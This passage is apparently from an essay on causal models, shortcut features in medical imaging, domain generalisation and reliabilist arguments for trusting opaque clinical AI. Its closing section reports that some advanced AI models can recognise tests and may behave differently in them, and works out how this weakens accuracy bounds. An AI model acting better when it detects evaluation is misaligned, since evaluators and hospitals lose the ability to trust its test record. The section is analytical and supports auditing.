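If the V terms are independent and follow bell curves with variances 2.25, 2/9 and 0.5, this model gives every combination of smoking, damage and coughing the same probability as before. But in it, coughing damages the lungs, so a medicine that reduced coughing by one unit would reduce the damage by 0.89. As with the barometer, more records would not help us tell which model is right.

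Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data leave some interventional questions open, and observational and interventional data together leave some counterfactual ones open. More computing power doesn't help. People have to run experiments or make assumptions, such as that coughing does not cause smoking. Bareinboim (2025) describes a general procedure that takes a question, some data and a diagram of the assumed causes, and determines whether the data and assumptions are enough to answer the question. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on a UCLA website, randomised trials can answer interventional questions, but counterfactual ones require the causal model's equations or some of their properties.

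Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he considers beyond the reach of systems that learn only associations. Most predictive models are such systems, since developers fit them to records of which things occurred together. This limit comes from the data, not the type of software. A neural network fitted to the results of a randomised trial can estimate the effect of a treatment, because the researchers intervened by assigning the treatment at random.

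### When an effect predicts better than a cause

Suppose a clinic wants to estimate lung damage from smoking and coughing. If it uses smoking alone, its best estimate is X₁ itself, which misses Y by U₂ and so has a mean squared error of 1. Coughing is a better guide. It misses Y only by U₃, whose variance is a quarter as large. The best combination weights each variable in inverse proportion to the variance of its miss, in the ratio 1 to 4:

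Ŷ = 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂

The error of this estimate is 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.2, a fifth of the error from using the cause alone. Doctors also use effects to infer a cause when they diagnose a disease from its symptoms.

One extra unit of smoking adds a full unit of lung damage, but smoking has a weight of only 0.2 in the estimate because coughing already provides most of the information. The estimate still works if people start to smoke more, because each extra unit of smoking raises both lung damage and coughing by one unit, and the estimate rises by 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. It can become less accurate if the link between damage and coughing changes. For example, if the clinic adopts a cruder questionnaire, so that the variance of U₃ grows to v, the error becomes 0.04 + 0.64v. This exceeds 1 only when v exceeds 1.5, six times its original value.

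The link could also reverse, so that patients with worse damage cough less. This might happen if doctors gave strong cough medicine to the sickest patients. In the extreme case X₂ = −Y + U₃, the difference between Y and the estimate is 1.6U₁ + 1.8U₂ − 0.8U₃, and the error is 2.56 + 3.24 + 0.16 = 5.96. Someone who ignored the records and guessed the average for every patient would have an error of only 2.

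| Conditions in use | Error using X₁ alone | Error using 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1 | 0.2 |
| Variance of U₃ rises to 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Variance of U₃ rises to 2 | 1 | 1.32 |
| Somebody sets X₂ at random, with its old variance | 1 | 3.08 |
| Link from Y to X₂ changes sign | 1 | 5.96 |

When somebody sets X₂ by hand, the estimate changes by 0.8 for each unit change in X₂, but Y does not change. Because X₂ can be set to any value, any estimate that gives it weight can have an arbitrarily large error. The causal predictor, which uses X₁ alone, still has an error of 1. In this sense it is the safest choice against arbitrary interference with the inputs. But a clinic that chose it would have five times the error in every year in which nothing changed.

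### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that predicts well in the training data but would stop predicting if conditions changed. Coughing is a shortcut only if it is likely to stop predicting lung damage. With medical images, developers often don't know which features their network uses, so they cannot easily judge how likely those features are to fail.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse at hospitals that had not supplied their training images. The networks could also identify which hospital an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common in the images from one hospital than in those from another, so identifying the hospital helped a network predict the diagnosis. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues found a similar problem in systems for detecting COVID-19. These systems relied partly on features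 outside the lungs, such as the markers that show the patient's left or right side, and their accuracy dropped at new hospitals.

The hospital and the marker are correlated with illness because of how hospitals admit and photograph patients, not because they cause it. A network that uses them will therefore score better when tested on images from the same hospitals.

*RoentMod* (2025) describes a different kind of shortcut. Developers often train one network to detect many conditions, and when two diseases tend to occur together, the network might raise its score for one because it has detected the other. The RoentMod program edits real chest X-rays to produce counterfactual versions, so that researchers can change what an image shows and see how a classifier's scores respond. The tests indicated that leading multi-condition models may be using such shortcuts. The edits show what causes the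 model's output, but researchers need medical knowledge to decide which of those causes are shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) deals with real-world shortcuts in a newer kind of model, MedCLIP, which learns from medical images and text together.

### Do causal features work better in new places?

If shortcuts fail in new conditions and causes do not, developers might do better to use only causes, but they first have to find them. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) use this stability to identify causes. Their method compares data from several settings and keeps each set of variables whose relation to the outcome is the same in every setting.

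Suppose a second clinic has heavier smokers and a cruder coughing questionnaire. Average lung damage differs between the clinics, so a model with no inputs fails the test. Any model that uses coughing also fails, because the best weight for coughing is lower at the second clinic. Only the relation between smoking and damage stays the same. The true set of causes will pass the test with high probability, provided the method's assumptions hold. Other sets may also pass if the settings are too similar. The method then identifies as causes only the variables that all the passing sets share, and there may be none.

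In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested the more general hope that causal features carry over better. They used tables of personal data for 16 prediction tasks, including predicting income, unemployment, voting, diabetes and death in hospital. In each task, they trained models on some groups or places, called domains, and tested them on another. Using published research and medical advice, they sorted the features into those that almost certainly influence the outcome, a larger set that arguably does, and, in five tasks, those that the outcome influences.

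For diabetes, where the domains were racial groups, only four of the 25 features counted as clearly causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set had 17 features, including obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but which people also change after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease counted as effects. For deaths in hospital, five of 7,491 features were clearly causal.

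Models that used all the features were, within statistical error, the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in the new ones. The clearly causal features often gave so little information that in seven tasks the models using only those features mostly predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Causal models also lost no less accuracy than the others when moved to a new domain, except in predicting hospital deaths, where the causal model was stable because it predicted the same outcome for nearly everyone. In all five tasks where some features were known effects of the outcome, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain.

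Methods that automatically search for stable relations did no better than ordinary methods that were given the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction to six tasks, and it returned causes in only one. Another causal search algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is much more plausibly a result.

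*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets and found that ordinary training, done carefully, did as well as the methods designed for new domains.

Critics have questioned what the 16 tasks can show. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) found that, in the three tasks with the largest gaps, many of the features labelled causal had the least stable relation to the outcome. In the income task, these included race and place of birth. Many non-causal features hardly shifted. In theory, the relation between an outcome and its causes stays fixed only if the model includes all the causes, and these datasets surely leave some out. In a simulation much like the smoking example, the causal predictor performed better once Machlanski and colleagues reversed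 the sign of the relation between the non-causal features and the outcome.

This reply keeps the theory intact, which Nastl and Hardt had not disputed, but it gives less support to the practical advice. If careful researchers choose features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and their relation to it still shifts because some other cause is missing, a hospital or employer choosing features from similar data has no reason to expect better results.

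Missing causes may also explain why the extra features help. *When Shift Happens* (Gowtham Reddy Abbavaram and colleagues, 2025) considers a hidden factor that affects both the inputs and the outcome and is more common in some places than in others. The relation between inputs and outcome can then differ from place to place, even though it is the same everywhere among people with the same value of the hidden factor. A feature that neither causes the outcome nor results from it may still carry information about that factor, and including it makes the relation more stable.

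*When Shifts Happen*, by Reddy and colleagues, reports experiments in which a standard method built from decision trees scored 69.9 per cent in new domains with causal features, 76.7 per cent with arguably causal ones and 77.0 per cent with all features. Nearly all of the gain came from features that may well be causes. A neural network scored slightly lower with all features (73.3 per cent) than with the arguably causal ones (73.8 per cent). These results are stronger evidence for including uncertain causes than for including every feature.

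Another objection, raised in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, is that many popular benchmarks (the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods) contain no shifts of the kind that make shortcuts harmful, so ordinary training was bound to look good on them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* adds that averages can hide failures, because widely used benchmarks contain coherent groups of cases for which higher accuracy in the training domain does not bring higher accuracy elsewhere.

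A benchmark made of ordinary differences between places is the right test for someone moving an income model from one American state to another. It is a much weaker test of how a model will perform when treatment changes. Nastl and Hardt themselves name predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, the problem in the asthma case, as a task where causal methods may help.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) examines when causal knowledge helps if developers also have a few labelled cases from the new population. In its example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in a population with a different range of skin tones. One symptom is known to look different there, while the other may or may not. A model using only the causes is safe, but one that also uses the second symptom may be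 much better. Developers can use the new cases to choose between the two models if the difference in their errors, Δ, is large enough. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ, and with far fewer, no algorithm can choose reliably, even with unlimited data from the original population. Large shifts tend to produce large differences in error, so causal knowledge helps most when conditions change a great deal. This agrees with the smoking example, where the noise had to grow sixfold before the causal predictor performed better.

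### What an agent that adapts to every change must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind prove that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its conditions must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal. It adapts if it keeps its regret small, where regret is how far it falls short of the best possible choice under the new conditions.

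The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices. In a simplified case with invented numbers, an agent guesses whether a patient has a disease and scores a point if it is right. Researchers tell it that a fraction q of patients come from a group in which everybody has taken a drug, and that the rest come from a group in which everybody has the disease. If the drug leaves 20 per cent of people with the disease, the overall rate is 0.2q + (1 − q). An ideal agent will guess "disease" while this rate exceeds one half and switch when q passes 0.625. Someone who sees only where the agent switches can calculate that 20 per cent of people who take the drug have the disease. With enough such mixtures, covering every variable, an observer can recover the whole network of causes that bear on the agent's goal.

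The assumptions are strong. The agent must do well after every mixture of "local" interventions, which fix or transform a variable without reference to the others. These interventions must cover all the environment's variables, including those the agent cannot observe. The best choice must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent could succeed without knowing about it. The agent's actions must not affect the environment on the way to its goal. The result can still fail, but only in finely tuned environments. If the agent is good but not optimal, an observer recovers an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. When the agent's regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

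Richens and Everitt allow the agent to know what has changed, which makes its task easier and the theorem stronger. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. She can't experiment there, so she has to work out which diseases the treatment will have cured and what side effects to expect. The theorem implies that a medical AI that could do this for all such changes would need similar causal knowledge.

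According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions, dropping the assumption that the agent's actions don't affect its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that different abilities, such as coping with new environments and taking on new goals, require different amounts of causal knowledge. It also proves that an agent that optimizes only for immediate results can be optimal without learning how its actions change the state of the world.

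The theorem applies to prediction tasks, where the action is the forecast, but ordinary predictors do not satisfy its main condition. In the smoking example, the best estimate is 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ before the sign of the coughing link flips and 0.2X₁ − 0.8X₂ afterwards. An agent that knew about the flip and understood what causes coughing could switch between the two formulas and keep its error at 0.2. A fixed formula can't switch, so even the causal predictor falls short. Its error is stable at 1, but that is five times what an adaptive agent could achieve. High accuracy on test data, or at three or four new hospitals, is therefore not evidence, under this theorem, that a model has learned causes.

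Richens and Everitt also argue that the result reduces the worry about black boxes, because people could always extract an interpretable causal model of the controlled system from a sufficiently robust controller. That model would explain the system, but it might leave the controller's own calculations as obscure as before. Extracting it would also require observing the controller's choices under a vast range of interventions, and a hospital that could carry out all those interventions could discover the causes with little need for the controller.

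### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A forecast can also cause changes itself, because people use it to decide what to do. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how a model can harm patients and look more accurate as a result.

One example is radiotherapy that eases symptoms near the end of life. A medical centre wants to spare patients needless side effects, so it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the patients who gain little and denies treatment to those who would have benefited.

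In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70 per cent of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive with treatment and 20 per cent without. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 55 per cent of all patients survive and the model's AUC is 0.65. Under the new policy, 45 per cent survive and the AUC rises to 0.75. The patients the model predicted would die now die more often, partly because the centre stopped treating them.

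van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on it. They prove their results for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past in which doctors treated either everybody or nobody. In this setting the harm does not depend on how accurate the model was on the old data, so a successful validation at other hospitals offers no protection. Their simulations suggest that harmful cases do not require extreme treatment effects.

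A model's AUC can fall because using the model helps patients. If doctors who previously treated nobody start giving an effective drug to patients the model rates at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have one, and the model will be worse at separating patients who have heart attacks from those who don't. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw this model and keep the radiotherapy model. Acting on the asthma rule would also have lowered the AUC, but by harming patients rated low-risk.

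Hospitals can also check whether a model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 40 per cent of the patients given a 40 per cent chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example this check would reveal a problem, because only 20 per cent of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But a model that helps doctors save lives also loses its calibration, because patients do better than it forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes, and so was useless for their decisions.

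To decide whom to treat, the centre needs to know how each kind of patient would fare with radiotherapy and without it, which is an interventional question. It cannot learn this from its old records, because everyone in them received radiotherapy, just as the pneumonia records included nobody treated at home.

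## Can a record of success justify trust without an explanation?

A medical centre can run a randomised trial to test whether a model's advice helps patients. If patients treated on that advice live longer than the others, the centre has a good reason to keep using the model, even if nobody can say how it arrives at its scores. Doctors already accept drugs on such evidence. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that they should judge predictive models the same way. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) credits him with first stating this view, a form of reliabilism, in the debate about machine learning in clinics.

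### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

London begins with the expectation, which goes back to the ancient Greeks, that experts can explain their recommendations by citing causes. A structural engineer, for example, knows what affects the strength of a bridge, can calculate how a design will behave under load, and can tell a client which features are necessary and which are a matter of taste. Her explanations help other people check her decisions and hold her responsible for avoidable mistakes.

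Engineers can meet this standard because they know most of the relevant causes, but doctors often don't. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although they are still uncertain how it works. Clinical judgement also goes beyond what trials have established. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with several other illnesses relies on associations that she may not be able to state, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. London concludes that an opaque model based on associations is not very different from much of ordinary medicine.

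Theories about how diseases and drugs work have also been unreliable guides. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last phase of trials before approval fail. Some plausible theories did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Other doctors relied on a mistaken theory of how drugs worked when they treated advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant.

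Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues add the example of dopamine in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). Dopamine increases urine output, so doctors gave it to prevent acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Randomised trials later linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

London concludes that when causal knowledge is incomplete, showing that a method works matters more than explaining why it works. A hospital that rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic models because it is opaque will miss more diseases or order more unnecessary tests. He also thinks readable models can lead people to mistake associations for causes, and then to use the models for decisions on which nobody has tested them.

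The history supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that doctors should not act on an untested explanation, but it does not show that an explanation adds nothing to a good test. The trials that exposed the errors about mastectomy and dopamine were experiments on treatments, whereas developers usually test a predictive model by comparing its outputs with known answers. London recognizes this difference and attaches strict conditions to his proposal.

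### Approval for a tested use

London wants regulators to approve a model for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for a specific illness, and to discourage likely but untested uses. Developers would test the model on several datasets that reflect the variety of real conditions and look for where it stops being accurate. Before hospitals adopted it, researchers would compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals would then keep auditing it as conditions changed.

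Under these rules, hospitals could not have used the pneumonia models to decide whom to send home, because the models' record covered only deaths among inpatients. Grote praises the emphasis on patients' outcomes, since a more accurate diagnosis does not always benefit the patient.

Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, supports a similar position. In her view, interpretability is one of several means to the ends people want it for, so a model that lacks it may still achieve those ends another way. Grote also judges opacity by whether it interferes with a purpose, such as making a model work in new hospitals. Developers could do this without understanding the model, either by training it on data so varied that it would rarely encounter anything new or by removing misleading features from the data.

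Grote doubts that either would be enough by itself. Privacy rules keep medical datasets small, and medical images usually contain too many misleading features for developers to remove them all. If he is right, Krishnan's claim may be true in general but of little help to a particular hospital, which needs an alternative that is available to it.

### Computational reliabilism

London's argument depends on the state of medical knowledge. Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has developed a more general theory, computational reliabilism, under which people can justifiably believe an algorithm's output if they have evidence that the algorithm is reliable. He first applied it to computer simulations. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to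 produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck.

Durán and Formanek replace Goldman's general process with a simulation. They hold that scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results if it is reliable, even though no human could check all its steps. This makes the theory externalist, because it allows facts beyond the believer's awareness to justify her belief. Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. Durán also uses "internal" and "external" to describe evidence about an algorithm. Internal evidence comes from tracing the variables and functions that led to an output, and external evidence comes from tests, past performance and expert scrutiny.

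Durán and Formanek ask scientists to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to judge a simulation reliable, whereas Goldman does not require a believer to show that the process is reliable. A simulation of racial segregation, for example, deserves no trust if its starting arrangement comes from a faulty random-number generator. This requirement gives internalists some of what they want, although the reasons concern the checks and not every step of the calculation. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

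They name four sources of reliability. The strongest is verification and validation. To verify a simulation, scientists check that the program solves its equations correctly, and to validate it they compare its results with observations. Another is robustness, which scientists test by checking whether models built in different ways agree. Epidemiologists did this with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of populations linked by travel. The remaining two are the past successes and failures of the methods used, and expert knowledge, which is weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

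Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply these four indicators to medical AI. They argue that explanation tools only move the problem, because a second program meant to explain the first may be just as opaque, and someone must then show that it is right. Yet they also propose transparency as an additional indicator of reliability. At one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

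They also distinguish being justified in believing an output from being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Two cautious doctors could both believe the warning but disagree about which risk to take. One gives antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill.

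### Accuracy is not enough for Durán

In *Beyond Transparency* (2026), the latest version of the theory, Durán sorts the indicators into three types: technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge in the algorithm, and scrutiny by scientists and other communities. He defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, not merely a record of having done so. High accuracy is necessary, but he insists that it is not sufficient.

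Durán's main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from more than 1,850 photographs of faces. They reported an AUC of 0.954. Durán reads this as about 95 per cent of faces classified correctly, although an AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still thinks its output gave them no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network made no use of what researchers know about either.

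Durán's verdict is surely right, but reliability alone may not explain it. He doubts that the network would stay as accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs. If it would not, it is unreliable in the ordinary sense, and better testing would show this. If it stayed accurate everywhere, a follower of Goldman would have to accept that its outputs justify beliefs about who has a conviction. Durán rejects the network however accurate it is, so his theory requires more than a tendency to be right. It requires a connection to existing knowledge, which is also part of what people want from an explanation.

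Another of Durán's examples makes it harder to separate external evidence from internal. BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data, identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system contains a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán uses the graph to illustrate how transparency could justify the result, and later counts it as an external indicator of reliability. Outsiders can learn from the documentation that developers included such knowledge, but confirming that it influenced the recommendation would require looking inside the system.

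Grote finds computational reliabilism too vague to guide hospitals. Durán and Jongsma define a reliable system as one whose next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that once succeeded by luck. Grote points out that a slightly better successor to a very poor model could pass this test. He wants fixed standards of accuracy and robustness, and procedures for checking each indicator of reliability. Durán's 2026 chapter does not meet this demand, since he says he has no complete answer to how people should weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. A hospital could use his list of indicators to decide what to investigate, but not how much evidence is enough.

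*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) raises the separate problem that a reliable model can fail to give its users knowledge. The paper compares the beliefs people form from such models to Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. For example, a person might read the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. It also compares them to beliefs based purely on statistics. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery has excellent grounds for thinking that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows it will.

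A reliabilist can answer that a hospital needs a good reason to act, whether or not that reason amounts to knowledge. This seems enough for the lottery, where the odds are exactly as she thinks, but it is less reassuring about the clock. Like the clock, a network that recognises pneumonia from a hospital's marker on the X-ray is right by luck, and it will start to fail when the marker changes.

### What a test without errors proves

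Suppose a hospital tests a model on 3,000 cases drawn at random from its patients, and the model makes no errors. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of getting n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that the result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

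If a model makes no errors in 3,000 test cases, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would find at least one error more than 95 per cent of the time. A single error would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent. A test without errors is strong evidence that the error rate is low, and nobody needs to understand the model to run it.

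The evidence is much weaker for small groups. If 1 per cent of the patients have a rare condition, the test includes only about 30 of them, and the same formula gives an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on their error rate. The model could therefore be wrong about nearly one in ten of these patients and still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing without an error. To bring their bound down to 0.1 per cent, the hospital would need 3,000 patients with the condition, which means testing about 300,000 patients if it samples at random. It could also seek out patients with the condition, but only if somebody has already thought to check that group, and the Pittsburgh team were afraid of the groups they had not thought of.

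Checking many small groups can also make a model look faultless in one of them by chance. If the model is wrong 9.5 per cent of the time in each of 20 groups of 30 patients, any one group has a 5 per cent chance of showing no errors, but the chance that at least one group will show none is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A hospital that looked only at that group would think the model was safe for those patients.

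The bound also counts all errors equally. Durán mentions Humphreys's concern about errors that are too rare to affect the statistics but serious when they happen. One of Durán's examples is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose developers did not test its software thoroughly enough to catch the faults that gave patients overdoses. An error rate below 0.1 per cent may be excellent for sorting routine scans but unacceptable for setting a radiation dose.

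It can also be unclear what counts as an error. Pierce and colleagues describe a review that found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury among models for predicting it. Most of the models claimed to use the same international definition, but many left out urine output, its best indicator of how patients will fare. Even people who use that definition can disagree about whether "patient weight" means a measured, estimated or ideal weight. A model may match its own label almost perfectly while a doctor misunderstands what it has predicted and which treatment would help. Pierce and colleagues therefore require developers to state exactly what their terms mean, but don't require them to explain the model's calculations.

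All these figures assume that the cases the model is used on resemble those it was tested on. A hospital cannot use the formula to check this. If the model relies on a shortcut, or if doctors change their treatment because of its scores, the bound may not hold, and adding more cases from the old conditions will tighten it only for those conditions.

### How far the comparison with drugs goes

A randomised drug trial measures a causal effect, even if nobody knows the mechanism. A model can pass an accuracy test and still harm patients when doctors act on its predictions, as in the radiotherapy example, because the test does not measure the effect of acting on them. The history of aspirin therefore cannot justify adopting a model on accuracy alone. London could accept this, since he asks for trials that compare the model with standard care.

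Grote objects that hospitals may learn less from even such a trial than from a drug trial. Researchers often expect a drug's effect to carry over to ordinary practice, provided the trial included all the relevant groups of patients. But a model may perform differently at another hospital in the same city, because the staff there use different cameras or label their data differently. For example, one network detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists under training conditions, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it could not grade.

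Durán gives the similar example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the local doctors' choices. He concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. The disagreement shows how hard it can be to use a record from one country as evidence in another, though it does not prove that the system was wrong.

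The contrast with drugs is a matter of degree. Grote notes that philosophers disagree about how far drug trial results generalize, and a drug can work differently in patients unlike those in the trial. But doctors usually have some idea which differences between patients matter for a drug, such as age or kidney function. With an opaque model, the results could depend on something doctors don't expect to matter, such as lighting. Testing at each new site reduces this risk, but the extra work makes approving a model for general use less attractive than approving a drug.

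Véliz and colleagues, whom Pierce and colleagues quote, object to the aspirin analogy for two other reasons. First, the way aspirin works stays the same over time, while many opaque algorithms change as they receive new information. Regulators can address this by approving one fixed version and treating every update as a new product, though this gives up some of the benefit of a system that keeps learning. Second, how an algorithm works depends on people, while how aspirin works is a fact of nature. Doctors had no intelligible version of aspirin to choose instead, but developers may be able to build a readable model that does the same job as an opaque one, and Grote himself prefers this option for medicine.

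### Reliable for which patients?

How reliable a process is depends on which cases people count. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism, and it matters in practice when a doctor and a model disagree. A reliabilist might tell a hospital to follow whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people can assess reliability at many levels of abstraction, and that the answer may depend on the level.

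Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 96 per cent of adults and 70 per cent of children, while a doctor is right about 90 per cent of both. If one patient in ten is a child, the model's overall rate is 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 70 = 93.4 per cent. The model is more reliable than the doctor overall, but the hospital should trust the doctor when the patient is a child. The model might still do better than the doctor for children with a particular type of scan, and the comparison could change again within smaller groups.

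Narrow groups contain few test cases, so the hospital should not always use the narrowest group to which the patient belongs. Thirty cases without an error are still consistent with an error rate of 9.5 per cent, and a group containing only the patient has no record. Durán's definition does not settle which group to use, because someone still has to decide what counts as an "appropriate range of cases".

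London's rules offer a partial answer, since an approval that names a task and a type of patient makes the choice of population explicit. Regulators could require separate results for children if they had reason to think that age mattered. That reason would often come from medical knowledge, and sometimes from seeing how the model works. An explanation can therefore help people choose which tests to run, even if the tests provide most of the justification for trusting the model.

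### Accountability

Christian Herzog, who writes on the ethics of medical AI, objects that accuracy does not provide accountability. A hospital may know that a model is right 99 per cent of the time and still be unable to explain an error to the patient it harmed. Grote also worries that London's approach leaves doctors little to do but defer to the model, which makes it harder for them to decide on treatment with their patients.

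Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors are already responsible for using machines they can't fully explain, such as MRI scanners. A doctor needs to understand a machine well enough to use it properly and interpret its results, but she doesn't need to know its inner workings. They also think that a patient's freedom to choose depends more on whether she hears about several treatments and their risks than on whether anyone can explain how an algorithm ranked them. A system that offers only one treatment restricts her choice even if its code is clear.

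London's rules provide another kind of accountability. If regulators publish the uses for which a model has passed its tests, a patient can object when a hospital uses it for something else, and the hospital can't claim it didn't know.

These answers establish who is responsible for using a model, but they are less helpful to someone who wants to challenge a particular output. Suppose a patient's score is wrong because her record contains another person's test result. A published accuracy rate will not reveal the error, and she may not find out which entry to correct unless somebody can tell her what the score depended on. That explanation of the model would help her even if it did not mention any causes of disease.

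### Today's patient and future patients

Pierce and colleagues accept London's conclusion for everyday care but not for medicine as a whole. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit has no time to work out mechanisms, and she is justified in using the most accurate tool she has, even if the theory behind it later proves wrong. But the medical community has a duty to future patients to keep looking for causes.

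They use kidney injury as an example. Patients with sepsis who develop it die more often, and an accurate model could pick out those at risk. But sepsis can also kill in other ways, and kidney injury is associated with many other factors associated with death. Even if a treatment always prevented kidney injury, doctors could not predict how many lives it would save without knowing how much the injury itself contributes to the deaths. Better causal models would also help developers avoid predictions that rest on accidental features, which might eventually make predictive models more accurate.

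Pierce and colleagues do not think causal understanding can replace testing. Doctors had a physiological reason to give dopamine, but it took trials to show they should stop. A new model based on better theory would still have to be more accurate than the doctors or tools it replaced.

This division seems sound, although it does not show that the predictive model has to be explainable. A hospital can use an opaque model today while scientists study kidney injury in other ways. Opacity would slow improvements in care only if the model had captured something about the disease that researchers did not know and could not discover more easily elsewhere.

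### Models that recognise tests

Test results are a reliable guide to ordinary use only if a model behaves the same way in both. This was a safe assumption for the pneumonia models, which calculated a score from 46 findings and always gave the same score for the same findings. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that some advanced AI models can recognise when people are testing them, for example from features of the task that would be unusual in ordinary use. This ability does not prove that a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere, but evaluators can no longer assume that it doesn't.

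A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its test cases and makes no errors on them. On the remaining cases it has the same error rate, e, as in ordinary use. Its error rate in the test is then (1 − r)e. If it gets through 3,000 cases without an error, the earlier formula shows that (1 − r)e is probably below 0.1 per cent, so the bound on e is

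0.1% / (1 − r)

If the model recognises 90 per cent of the test cases, its error rate in use could be as high as 1 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, the bound rises to 10 per cent, and if it recognises all of them, the test gives no bound. Adding more cases of the same kind helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them, and evaluators may not know what share it recognises.

A model that responds to the signs of a test is a more serious problem for reliabilists than an ordinary change of hospital. Evaluators can test a model again at a new hospital, but another test of a model that responds to testing may have the same defect as the first. Durán defines reliability as a propensity, which correctly implies that a good record is not enough, but people still have to infer the propensity from some record.

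The model can distinguish a test from ordinary use only if its inputs differ, so evaluators can try to remove the differences. They could run it on real cases as they arrive, without acting on its outputs, and compare the outputs with what happens later. They could also check a random sample of its work after adoption. London wanted hospitals to keep auditing models because medical practice changes. If a model can detect tests, there is another reason to keep auditing it, because errors in ordinary use may be the only ones that show how it behaves outside tests.

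## Is a model people can read safer than an opaque one?

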